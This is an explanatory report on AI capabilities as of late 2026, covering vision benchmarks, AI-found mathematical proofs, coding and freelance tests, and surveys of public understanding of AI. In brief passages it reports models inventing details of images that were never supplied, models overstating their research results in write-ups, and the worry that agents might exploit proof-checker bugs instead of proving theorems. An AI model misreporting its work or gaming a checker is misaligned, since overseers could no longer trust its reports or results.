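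AI models started out poor at reading clocks but have improved quickly. The best score on ClockBench was 13.3% when the test came out in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 was right about half the time, still far less often than people. More training alone may not close the gap. Stanford HAI describes an experiment by Fu and co-workers, who trained a model on 5,000 artificial clock pictures. It improved on familiar styles but still failed on real photographs, distorted dials and thin hands. Confusing the hour hand with the minute hand also made it worse at judging where the hands pointed.

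How accurately models count depends heavily on what they are counting. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), every model counted up to four dots almost perfectly. GPT-5 mini stayed at least 80% accurate up to 7 dots, and Gemini 3.7 Flash up to about 150. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically used about 480 tokens of hidden reasoning before answering. When it had to write out its counting, it stayed at least 80% accurate only up to 80 dots.

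In photographs of varied objects, chatbots' counts were closer on average than those of a specialized counting program. Di and colleagues found an average error of 4.4 objects for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 16.7 for the specialized program, CountGD++, which may have had little training on such varied objects. But chatbots sometimes made very large errors in crowded scenes. Such errors were less common when an image generator put a red dot on every object and an ordinary program counted the dots.

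*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 13 November 2026) is the most recent broad test. It includes only questions that three people independently answered correctly and that a model couldn't answer from the text alone, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. GPT-6 Astra did best, answering 65.6% of the 2,876 questions correctly at least once in three attempts. On the counting questions, it scored only 27.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which beats young adults at spotting generated portraits, scored 10.7%.

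These scores understate how well the models would do in ordinary use, because Su and colleagues also removed questions that models could already answer easily. But the best-of-three rule tends to raise the scores.

Following lines and comparing shapes can be even harder. Zhang and colleagues made 17 kinds of puzzle, such as tracing a rope through its crossings, counting tangled loops, and finding which of many pairs of outlines don't match. They drew each puzzle with a program and had GPT-Image-2 turn it into a realistic picture. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the 85 puzzles and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. The people's scores show that nearly all the answers were still correct and visible after GPT-Image-2 redrew the puzzles.

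More reasoning barely helped. Coding agents that could write programs to analyse the pictures did better, solving between 24.7% and 50.6%, but they often failed to detect when their programs had gone wrong. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

The table gives the latest of these results. "Charts" refers to HumanSightBench's category for structured pictures.

| Task | Date | Best model tested | Model | People |
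|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading clocks (ClockBench) | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 50.6% | 90.1% |
| Tracing, counting and comparing (Zhang and colleagues) | July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 96.1% |
| Counting (HumanSightBench, best of three) | November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 27.5% | 100% by selection |
| Charts and similar (HumanSightBench, best of three) | November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 82.5% | 100% by selection |

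### Seeing or guessing

A model can answer a question about a picture correctly without using the picture. If the question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", the model can infer that there is a fracture and guess one of the more common types. Researchers can measure how much this matters by asking the same questions without the picture.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) gave four leading models from 2025 six well-known tests without the pictures or video. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual scores on average. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the average radiologist by more than 10%, although it never received an X-ray.

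Part of the retained score is luck. One of the six tests, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that normally scored 80% on it would average 50% by guessing at random, which is 62.5% of its normal score. The text-only model had also trained on over half a million questions from the collection. Its success shows that many answers can be worked out from the questions' wording, but it doesn't show that chatbots answer them in the same way.

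Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the picture, which left about a quarter of the questions in each of three tests. Some of the removed questions may have been answered correctly by chance rather than from the text, because if three models each guess independently among four options, at least one will be right 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³).

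The model had answered all the remaining questions wrongly without the pictures, so it would get every one wrong again if it ignored the pictures and repeated its earlier answers. With the pictures restored, GPT-5.1 got 67.1% of these questions right on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, so it must have been using the pictures. On MicroVQA, which covers microscope images, it got only 15.4% right, down from its original score of 61.5% and below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. GPT-5.1 therefore seems to get a good deal of information from university-level diagrams and very little from microscope images, although its original scores on the two tests were only 14.5 points apart.

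The balance varied with the test in other experiments too. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the picture and 5% to 9% without it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that accuracy on some tasks fell by up to 60 percentage points without the images. On one multiple-choice task, however, Gemma 4 scored 100% without images because the fixed layout of the options revealed the answer.

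Removing only part of an image gives results that are harder to interpret. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) deleted 75% of the visual tokens before they reached the language model, then asked whether particular objects were in the picture. For two of the models, accuracy fell by only about 3%. The models may have been guessing, or the remaining tokens may have been enough to recognise a dog, since the encoder had already spread information between patches. Asking how many dogs there were or which way they faced would make the same deletion a much stronger test.

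Models can also describe pictures that don't exist. Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images without supplying the images, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked for a diagnosis, Gemini 3 Pro often reported urgent conditions such as heart attacks and skin cancer. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, a model may produce an alarming diagnosis instead of asking for the file.

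Training appears to make a large difference to this fault. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) gave nine open models blank images and asked questions about them. The Qwen3-VL models declined to answer 93% to 98% of the time, while Pixtral-12B gave an answer 72% of the time. In a blinded check, people found that 80% of invented answers of one common type contained no sign that the image had been blank.

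## Code, mathematics and paid work

The models that can rarely trace a rope through its crossings do far better at mathematics and programming. In both fields, a program can often check an answer without human help. It can pass or fail a proof written in a suitable computer language, or a software repair that comes with tests. Developers can use these checks to train models on such verifiable tasks, and outsiders can use them to confirm the results.

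### Learning from answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts instead of on examples to copy. Details differ between companies, but with checkable answers, one round typically goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, say 16.
2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward, which is 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one.
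3. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's own reward. The difference is the attempt's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative one less probable.
5. The model goes on to the next problem, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times.

Suppose two of the 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.125, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong one has −0.125. If all 16 fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will have at least one success to learn from in about 15% of its groups, while one that succeeds once in a million attempts will almost never have any. This kind of training is therefore best at making a model reliable on problems it already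 solves occasionally.

In a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes, Andrej Karpathy named three conditions that decide how far an AI can "practice" a task. The AI must be able to restart the task from the same point (resettable), attempt it many times (efficient) and have each attempt scored automatically (rewardable). Proofs and code often meet all three. A lawsuit fails the first two, because nobody can rerun a trial and each one takes months.

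Karpathy used these conditions to explain why AI's abilities are so uneven. In the same post, which MarketNews reprinted, he wrote that verifiable tasks progress rapidly, possibly beyond top experts, while creative and strategic tasks lag. Progress on creative and strategic tasks depends on imitation, or on skills carrying over from verifiable tasks. *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, a summary of his 2026 talk, contrasts this pattern with ordinary software, which automates whatever people can specify in code.

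Verifiability only partly explains which tasks models can do. Clock reading is verifiable, since a program can draw a clock for any chosen time, yet models were still far worse at it than people in March 2026. Progress also depends on what developers choose to train on. Karpathy made this point in the 2026 talk, according to Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, using the improvement in chess from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as his example. Karpathy expects AI to be able to do everything eventually, and thinks verifiability mainly determines the order in which tasks are solved.

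### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is the only field where "unsolved" and "solved" apply literally. A theorem needs only one correct proof, so one correct attempt out of k (best-of-k success) is enough if a checker can identify it.

The usual checker is Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Once a proof is written in Lean, a small program called the kernel tests every step against fixed rules of logic. People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

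Progress on open problems was modest until recently. In 2025, mathematicians tried Google's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. By August 2026, an early version of GPT-6 Astra had produced new results on ten problems of substantial interest to specialists. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at about $2,000. The model also wrote a Lean proof of each result.

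On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

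OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on 372, or roughly 9%. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI presented 63% of the 372 as fully solved (about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted) and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples. The rest were mostly general proofs, which a computer search is much less likely to find by chance.

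The collection covers some central questions of computer science. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a manuscript on multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, compared with about n³ for the school method. Another manuscript is about colouring the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. According to its title, five colours aren't enough.

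About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI warned that, among the others, "some of the unformalized results could have issues", and it withdrew three manuscripts the day after release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. Lean catches mistakes like sign errors, so readers can rely on the papers that came with Lean code, but the rest still need refereeing.

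The table lists the best-known results of the autumn. Three of them concern the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

| Problem | Made public in 2026 | What the proof establishes | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (Millennium Prize) | September | The equations of fluid motion can break down | Lean |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | By 19 October | A weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis | Human experts |
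| Local smoothing conjecture | 26 October | A limit on how sharply waves can focus | Lean |
| Yang–Mills existence (half of a Millennium Prize problem) | 26 October | The theory is well defined in four dimensions | Lean and five outside experts |
| Riemann hypothesis (Millennium Prize) | 20 November | Where the zeros of the zeta function lie | Lean and several other checkers |

The local smoothing conjecture dates from 1991. OpenAI's models found a proof on 18 October 2026 and formalised it in Lean the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn round. Human mathematicians had settled Kakeya in three dimensions only in 2025.

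Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. The prize problem is to show that the quantum version of the theory makes mathematical sense and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's proof covers the first part. A committee of outside experts accepted it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), but objected that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the human work behind it. The mass gap was still unproven in late November, as Kagan-Kans (2026) reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.

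The Navier–Stokes proof also set off a dispute about credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes rumours among mathematicians about the proof's origins, and OpenAI denied all the allegations. These disputes affect how much of each achievement belongs to the AI, but not whether the proofs are correct. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), researchers now also use a Lean proof as a time-stamp to claim credit for a theorem before they have written an explanation of it.

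### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the prime numbers in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable values of s is the endless sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to almost all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that wherever the function equals zero, apart from known exceptions, the real part of s is exactly ½. The positions of these zeros control how irregularly the primes occur. If the hypothesis holds, the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is off by little more than √x. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis is only that the real parts of these zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1.

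In August 2026, a staff member at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the full hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed, but raised the share of zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was a reasonable reading of the result, because a single exception among the remaining 32.8% of zeros would have disproved the hypothesis, but it turned out to be a poor guide to when the hypothesis would be solved.

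On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found working with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more than people have ever written in the language. Within a day, volunteers had confirmed that it was correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the four things they checked:

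1. The formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same proof file.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the two.
4. Every step is valid. Lean's own kernel and several other checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

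A proof could also be invalid because it assumes its own conclusion. To rule this out, Sutherland (2026) listed the assumptions behind the main theorems in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* and found only Lean's three standard ones.

Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that, earlier in the year, AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen any agent try this without being told to, but he responded to the worry by building con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. It was ready just in time for the Riemann proof.

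The Riemann hypothesis, proved in November, is a much better test of AI than earlier problems because people had named it in advance as the hardest target. When a company tries 4,000 problems and publishes 372, a sceptic can suppose that AI is solving whichever famous problems happen to suit it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who makes this argument and adds that only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. An expert worked with Claude on the proof, so it doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. The October release is better evidence of what a model can do from a single prompt.

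### Solving a problem and understanding it

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were using famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and colleagues (2026) accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they argue that a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that the race for solutions harms the field.

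Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for finding an idea that others could learn and use elsewhere, because a person could hardly do the first without the second. Mathematicians therefore had little reason to reward the two separately. The Riemann proof solves the problem but gives people almost no such idea. Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). Reading it at a page a minute for eight hours a day would take about 17 months.

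The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further than the medallists. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof has to be intelligible, shareable and a source of insight, so Alpöge's code doesn't qualify. This is a proposal about what "proof" should mean, and the hypothesis is true either way. Mathematicians have published many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis holds", and they can now drop that condition without understanding why the hypothesis is true. But they can't yet apply ideas from the proof to other problems, which is much of what they had hoped to gain from a proof.

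The gap may close with time. Human experts have already worked through the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and one mathematician called its implications "staggering". OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding AI's major results. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians who advise the company calling the October papers "the beginning, not the completion". Understanding also does not meet Karpathy's third condition, because no program can score whether a proof has taught anyone anything. By his account, AI should therefore improve more slowly at explaining proofs than it did at finding them.

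### Software

Karpathy says coding agents began to work in December 2025. This is one expert's judgement about daily use, and it needs evidence other than test scores, because an agent can pass many tests and still take more of a programmer's time than it saves.

For years, the leading test was SWE-bench Verified. It gave a model a real project's code and a description of a fault, then ran the project's tests on the model's repair. AI developers use nearly the same check as a reward in training. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct repairs. This can happen when a test requires, for example, the exact wording of an error message that the description never mentioned.

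Tests can also be too lenient. A repair may pass them all and still be hard to read, duplicate code elsewhere in the project, or break something that nobody wrote a test for. Passing the tests therefore doesn't guarantee that a repair is correct in the way that passing Lean's checker does for a proof.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses a stricter standard, grading a change on whether the project's maintainers would merge it (accept it into their code). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Maintainers would therefore reject about half of the top-scoring model's changes on these tasks. This is compatible with Karpathy's judgement, because an agent can be very useful to a programmer who reviews its work even if its changes are not yet reliable enough to merge without review.

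### Freelance projects

Most paid work can't be checked automatically. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent passes a project only if evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. An animation with one broken scene therefore gets no credit, even if the rest is good.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, the best score was 41.3%, by Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

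A simple calculation gives a sense of what the increase is worth to a client. Suppose the client tries an agent first, checks the result, and hires a professional for fee h if it isn't good enough. If the agent costs a, checking costs c, and the agent passes with probability p, the expected total is

a + c + (1 − p) · h

This is less than h whenever a + c is less than p · h. For a $500 project with a pass rate of 2.5%, trying the agent first saves money only if the agent and the check together cost less than $12.50. At 41.3%, the limit is about $206. The calculation assumes that the client's projects resemble those in the index, that the check catches every bad result and that the delay costs nothing.

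The 41.3% score is for freelance projects, which come with a written brief and a clear end. An employee also has to work out what needs doing and deal with colleagues over months, so the score doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of jobs. The client also can't know in advance which projects will pass, so somebody has to inspect every result.

On Karpathy's account, AI should have improved slowly at work that only people can judge. The first score of 2.5% fits that well, but the rise to 41.3% in 13 months fits less well. Skills from verifiable tasks may have carried over, since many digital projects involve writing code or operating software, or developers may have found usable automatic rewards, for example by having another model judge the work. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

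### Inventing a training method

AI research looks like a task that models should be good at, because it consists largely of code and its results are measurable. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a method for training AI, and compared their methods with a recent human one that neither had seen. The measure was

share of the gain = improvement from the model's method ÷ improvement from the human method

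Both models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, and their results are hard to interpret because they had already been exposed to the human method.

An earlier study had a similar outcome. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers the original researchers hadn't yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results.

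Karpathy's second condition may explain why AI can prove the local smoothing conjecture but cannot match one recent training method. A model can test a step in a proof in seconds, but to test a new training method it has to train another model, so a budget of thousands of dollars pays for relatively few attempts. The choice of what to try therefore matters much more, and making that choice is a strategic skill of the kind Karpathy expected to lag.

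If the cost of experiments is the obstacle, models should do much better when they can run far more of them, or when the experiments are small and cheap. If they still fell short, the problem would be their choice of ideas. Epoch AI's test covers only one method, and Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 with the version that leads the freelance index, so the 2% may already understate what the company's best model can do.

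## How far public understanding lags behind

Public lag is the delay between a change in what AI can do and the matching change in what most people believe it can do. For example, anyone who read about AI agents' first scores on the Remote Labor Index in 2025, but not the latest ones, now has a badly outdated idea of what agents can do. Researchers have hardly measured this lag, and the studies that come closest more often find people overrating AI than underrating it.

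### Measuring the lag

To measure the lag for one capability, a researcher needs two dates. One is when AI met a stated standard, such as transcribing phone calls with no more errors than a typical adult. The other is when more than half of people believed that it could. Then

public lag = date of majority belief − date the capability met the standard

Estimating when most people came to believe that AI could do a task takes at least two surveys with the same question. If 40% of people believed it in January 2025 and 60% in January 2026, the share probably passed 50% around July 2025. If models had met the standard for doing the task in January 2024, the lag was about 18 months. Models would meet a stricter standard later, which would shorten the lag even if nobody's beliefs changed. The lag is negative when most people believe AI can do a task before it can.

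Researchers asked the capability questions in each survey below only once, and they ran the same tasks on AI systems for only one of the surveys. The results therefore can't show how many months public understanding lags behind AI on any capability.

Polls on attitudes are far more common, but they don't measure how well people understand what AI can do. In one, 64% of US adults said AI is developing too fast (Bull, 2026). In a February poll by YouGov (2026), 58% said they had little or no trust in AI. People could give either answer because they know a lot about what AI can do or because they know very little.

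Forecasts are also a poor measure of what people know about current AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The staff may be better informed than the public, more optimistic about their own product, or both. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came five weeks after the survey was published, but because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, the two groups could still disagree about whether the forecast has come true.

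### The Ai2 quiz of July 2021

A 20-item quiz from the research institute Ai2 was meant to test "concrete AI knowledge rather than people's beliefs or perceptions", according to a newsletter from AI2 (2022). GeekWire reports that the polling firm Echelon Insights gave the quiz online to 1,547 US adults from 13 to 15 July 2021, with a sample that reflected the population by gender, age, race or ethnicity, education and region. People could answer "true", "false" or "don't know".

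Only 16% passed the quiz, and DeCario (2023), in *America needs AI literacy now*, took this as a sign that most Americans are "AI illiterate". Passing required more than 60%, or at least 13 correct answers. Someone who tossed a coin for every item would pass about 13% of the time, so the public did hardly better than chance by this measure. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* gives the pass mark as 12, which someone tossing a coin would reach 25% of the time, more often than the public passed. But the pass rate probably understates what people knew, because answering "don't know" on such a quiz scores worse than guessing.

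The table shows 13 of the items regraded. The 2021 answers and percentages come from DeCario and *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, and the last column is a judgement as of December 2026.

| Statement | Ai2's answer | Public in 2021 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI learns from large amounts of data | True | 73% said true | Still true |
| Smart speakers use AI | True | 78% said true | Still true |
| Phones use AI to recognise faces | True | A large majority said true | Still true |
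| Banks use AI to detect fraud | True | A large majority said true | Still true |
| AI can beat top chess players | True | About half said true | Still true |
| AI identifies common objects in photos as well as an adult | True | About half said true | True for naming objects, often false for counting them |
| AI drives as well as a human | False | About half said false | Depends on the roads and the measure |
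| AI can write basic programs by itself | False | 79% said true | True |
| AI transcribes conversations as well as an adult | False | 64% said true | Probably true for clear speech |
| AI is one program that can do a broad range of tasks | False | 70% said true | Partly out of date |
| AI understands cause and effect | False | 43% said true, 32% didn't know | Disputed |
| AI detects emotions as well as an adult | False | About a third said false | Depends on the test |
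| AI can think for itself | False | About a third said false | No agreed test |

All the outdated answers are among the items that Ai2 marked "false", as one would expect, since AI systems gain abilities much more often than they lose them.

The item on programming has changed most clearly, since coding agents now do far more than write basic programs. Ai2's answer was already debatable in July 2021. Hackaday's *GitHub Copilot and the unfulfilled promises of an artificial intelligence future* (2021) dates the first preview of Copilot, a tool that writes code for programmers, to late June, about two weeks before the quiz. Hackaday was unimpressed, noting that Codex, the OpenAI model behind Copilot, made many of the same blunders as its parent, GPT-3. By September, the New York Times had run the headline "A.I. Can Now Write Its Own Computer Code". The article, quoted in Slashdot's *Can a Code-Writing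 AI Be Good News For Humans?*, opens with a programmer giving Codex the sort of coding challenge used in job interviews.

By 2021, AI had written correct basic programs at least once, but its code was too unreliable to use without checking. Ai2 didn't specify in its item whether the standard was a single success or code reliable enough to use unchecked.

The majority belief that AI writes programs came early, but it probably wasn't based on knowledge of such systems, so it is weak evidence that the public was ahead of the experts. Few of the 79% who held it can have heard of a two-week-old preview for programmers. Nearly as many respondents (78%) agreed that smart speakers use AI, although Ai2 counted that statement as true and the one about programs as false. Many may have leaned towards "true" whenever a statement credited AI with something, much as some viewers call every picture AI-generated.

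DeCario explained the answer to the item about one program by calling AI programs "savants" that perform only narrow, well-specified tasks after extensive training. But the article is dated January 2023, seven weeks after the release of ChatGPT, which was already writing poems, recipes and code with a single model. The item's statement is still literally false, because AI consists of many programs. Its example of a broad range of tasks was completing sentences and controlling robots. AI is still weaker at controlling robots, and in 2025 Bengio and colleagues still listed useful housework among the things it couldn't do.

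Ai2 also asked about chest X-rays, the item on which Andrew Ng leaned towards "don't know". Radiology Business' *Man vs. Machine* describes an IBM program that did about as well as third-year radiology residents on 1,998 X-rays. The program detected 71.6% of findings, compared with 72.0% for the residents, and correctly ruled out 98.0% of absent findings, compared with 97.3%. The residents were better at locating subtle problems such as small nodules. The item asked about radiologists, and residents are still in training, so even a good comparison with residents doesn't settle the answer.

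Ai2's experts knew the field well, and many of their judgements were fair at the time. Oren Etzioni, its chief executive and DeCario's co-author, said in an October 2020 conversation published by Stanford HAI that nobody should rely on GPT-3 to take the SATs, the US college entrance tests, because it made huge errors. Five years later, the best models were outscoring human experts on graduate-level science questions.

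An outdated answer key penalises people who have kept up. Anyone who took the 2021 quiz today and correctly said that AI can write basic programs would lose a mark. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of tests of how competently people use generative AI, warns that questions about what models can do go out of date quickly. It recommends testing durable principles where possible and putting a date on each version of everything else.

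### Surveys and tests since 2024

*GenAI-101* (Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi, 2025) came closest to comparing beliefs with measured capability. In the spring of 2024, the researchers asked 568 US undergraduates to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely a chatbot was to respond correctly to each of 17 prompts. They also ran every prompt five times on each of three chatbots (ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, then also known as Bard) and converted the average success rate to the same scale. They counted students as overestimating the chatbots if their ratings were more than one point too high, and as underestimating them if more than one point too low.

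Students outside science and engineering overestimated the chatbots on 36.9% of prompts, and science and engineering students did so on 31.5%. Underestimates were less than half as common, at 15.0% for computer science students and 11.7% for the rest. One prompt asked for five words that each contain two a's, like "again". On this prompt, 84% of students thought a chatbot was "very likely" to succeed, but the chatbots usually gave words such as "banana", which has three. Of the students who used ChatGPT-3.5, 44% thought it was likely to name the winner of the 2024 Super Bowl correctly, although it had no internet access and its training data ended in 2023.

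The balance between the two errors depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Nobody can overestimate a chatbot on a task it always gets right, or underestimate it on one it always gets wrong. Rismanchian and colleagues deliberately included known weaknesses such as counting and mathematics, which gave people many chances to overestimate. Choosing tasks that chatbots did surprisingly well might have reversed the result.

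Averaging the three chatbots' success rates can also make a correct estimate look wrong. Suppose GPT-4 always succeeded on a prompt and the other two always failed. The average success rate would be one in three, or about 2.3 on the five-point scale, so a GPT-4 user who correctly answered 5 would count as overestimating. Rismanchian and colleagues defend the average by noting that users of different chatbots gave significantly different estimates on only 4 of the 17 prompts. So the students held similar beliefs, but GPT-4's users could still have been right more often.

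These results are also nearly three years old. A model that can run code can count the a's in a word with a one-line program, so the 84% would probably be right today. The study also found that students who knew more about how the models work overestimated them less, and this finding may be more durable. Each one-unit increase on the study's knowledge scale was associated with a drop of about 6 percentage points in overestimates.

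Most adults know little about how chatbots work. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed a survey of 2,301 US adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research ran in August 2025. Asked what a chatbot does when it answers a question, respondents chose as follows:

- 45% said that it looks up the exact answer in a database.
- 28% said that it guesses which words should come next, the correct answer.
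- 21% said that it follows a script of prewritten responses.
- 6% said that a person in the background writes each answer.

Regular users did no better, with 27% answering correctly. Only 51% of all respondents knew that "hallucination" means the AI has made something up, while 21% thought it meant the AI creates images in its mind.

Mishra worries that people who picture a database will trust the answers too much, which seems likely. But a person can understand how a system works and still misjudge what it can do. They might correctly say that chatbots guess the next word and wrongly conclude that chatbots can't solve a new mathematics problem. The answer key is also not entirely clear-cut, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply. They still don't retrieve a finished answer, but a user who has seen one list its web sources has some reason to think it looks things up.

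Tests of AI literacy cover a wider range of topics. A much-used framework by Long and Magerko, which Rismanchian and colleagues built on, includes "What can AI do?" among its five main questions. The largest recent test, reported in *From School AI Readiness to Student AI Literacy* (2026), gave ten questions about generative AI to more than 1.8 million vocational students. The share who answered correctly ranged from 67% on the easiest question to 8% on the hardest. If the hardest question had four options, random guessing would have scored 25%, so either a wrong belief is extremely common or the answer key has an error. The researchers kept the question because they considered its content important, although it barely separated strong students from weak ones.

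### Why beliefs fall behind

#### Free and old models

In April 2026, Karpathy contrasted a free voice mode, which stumbles over simple questions in videos people share for fun, with a paid coding agent, which can work on its own for a long time and reorganise an entire program. Both can come from the same company in the same month. People who know only one of them will disagree widely about what "AI" can do, even though they describe their own experience accurately.

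Surveys suggest this access gap is wide. In YouGov's February poll, 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly, so about 40% had tried it without making it a habit. Many of them may be judging today's AI by a model that its developer has since withdrawn. Few of the undergraduates surveyed in 2024 paid for a better model. A year after GPT-4's release, 68% mostly used the free ChatGPT-3.5 and only 19% used GPT-4.

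#### Progress in fields that few people use

A person who mainly asks AI for recipes sees little sign that it has improved at mathematics. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), help with coding was the least common use listed in April 2026, at 11%, compared with 26% for translation and 25% for recipes or cooking advice. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 29% named chatbots as the first technology that came to mind as AI, and 7% named images or video.

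Even large improvements are hard to notice on easy questions. Suppose someone asks a chatbot five simple questions a week, and a new model raises its accuracy from 95% to 99%. The user would see an error about every 20 weeks instead of every four, and could mistake the change for luck. The difference is obvious on long projects, where the pass rate can rise from almost zero to 40%, but few people try both models on such projects.

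This may also explain part of the gap Sacher and colleagues found in reported time savings at work. Among people who use AI in their jobs, 59% of Anthropic's staff said it cuts the time for at least one task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults. Staff at an AI company write a lot of code, so both groups may be reporting their own work correctly.

#### Remembered failures

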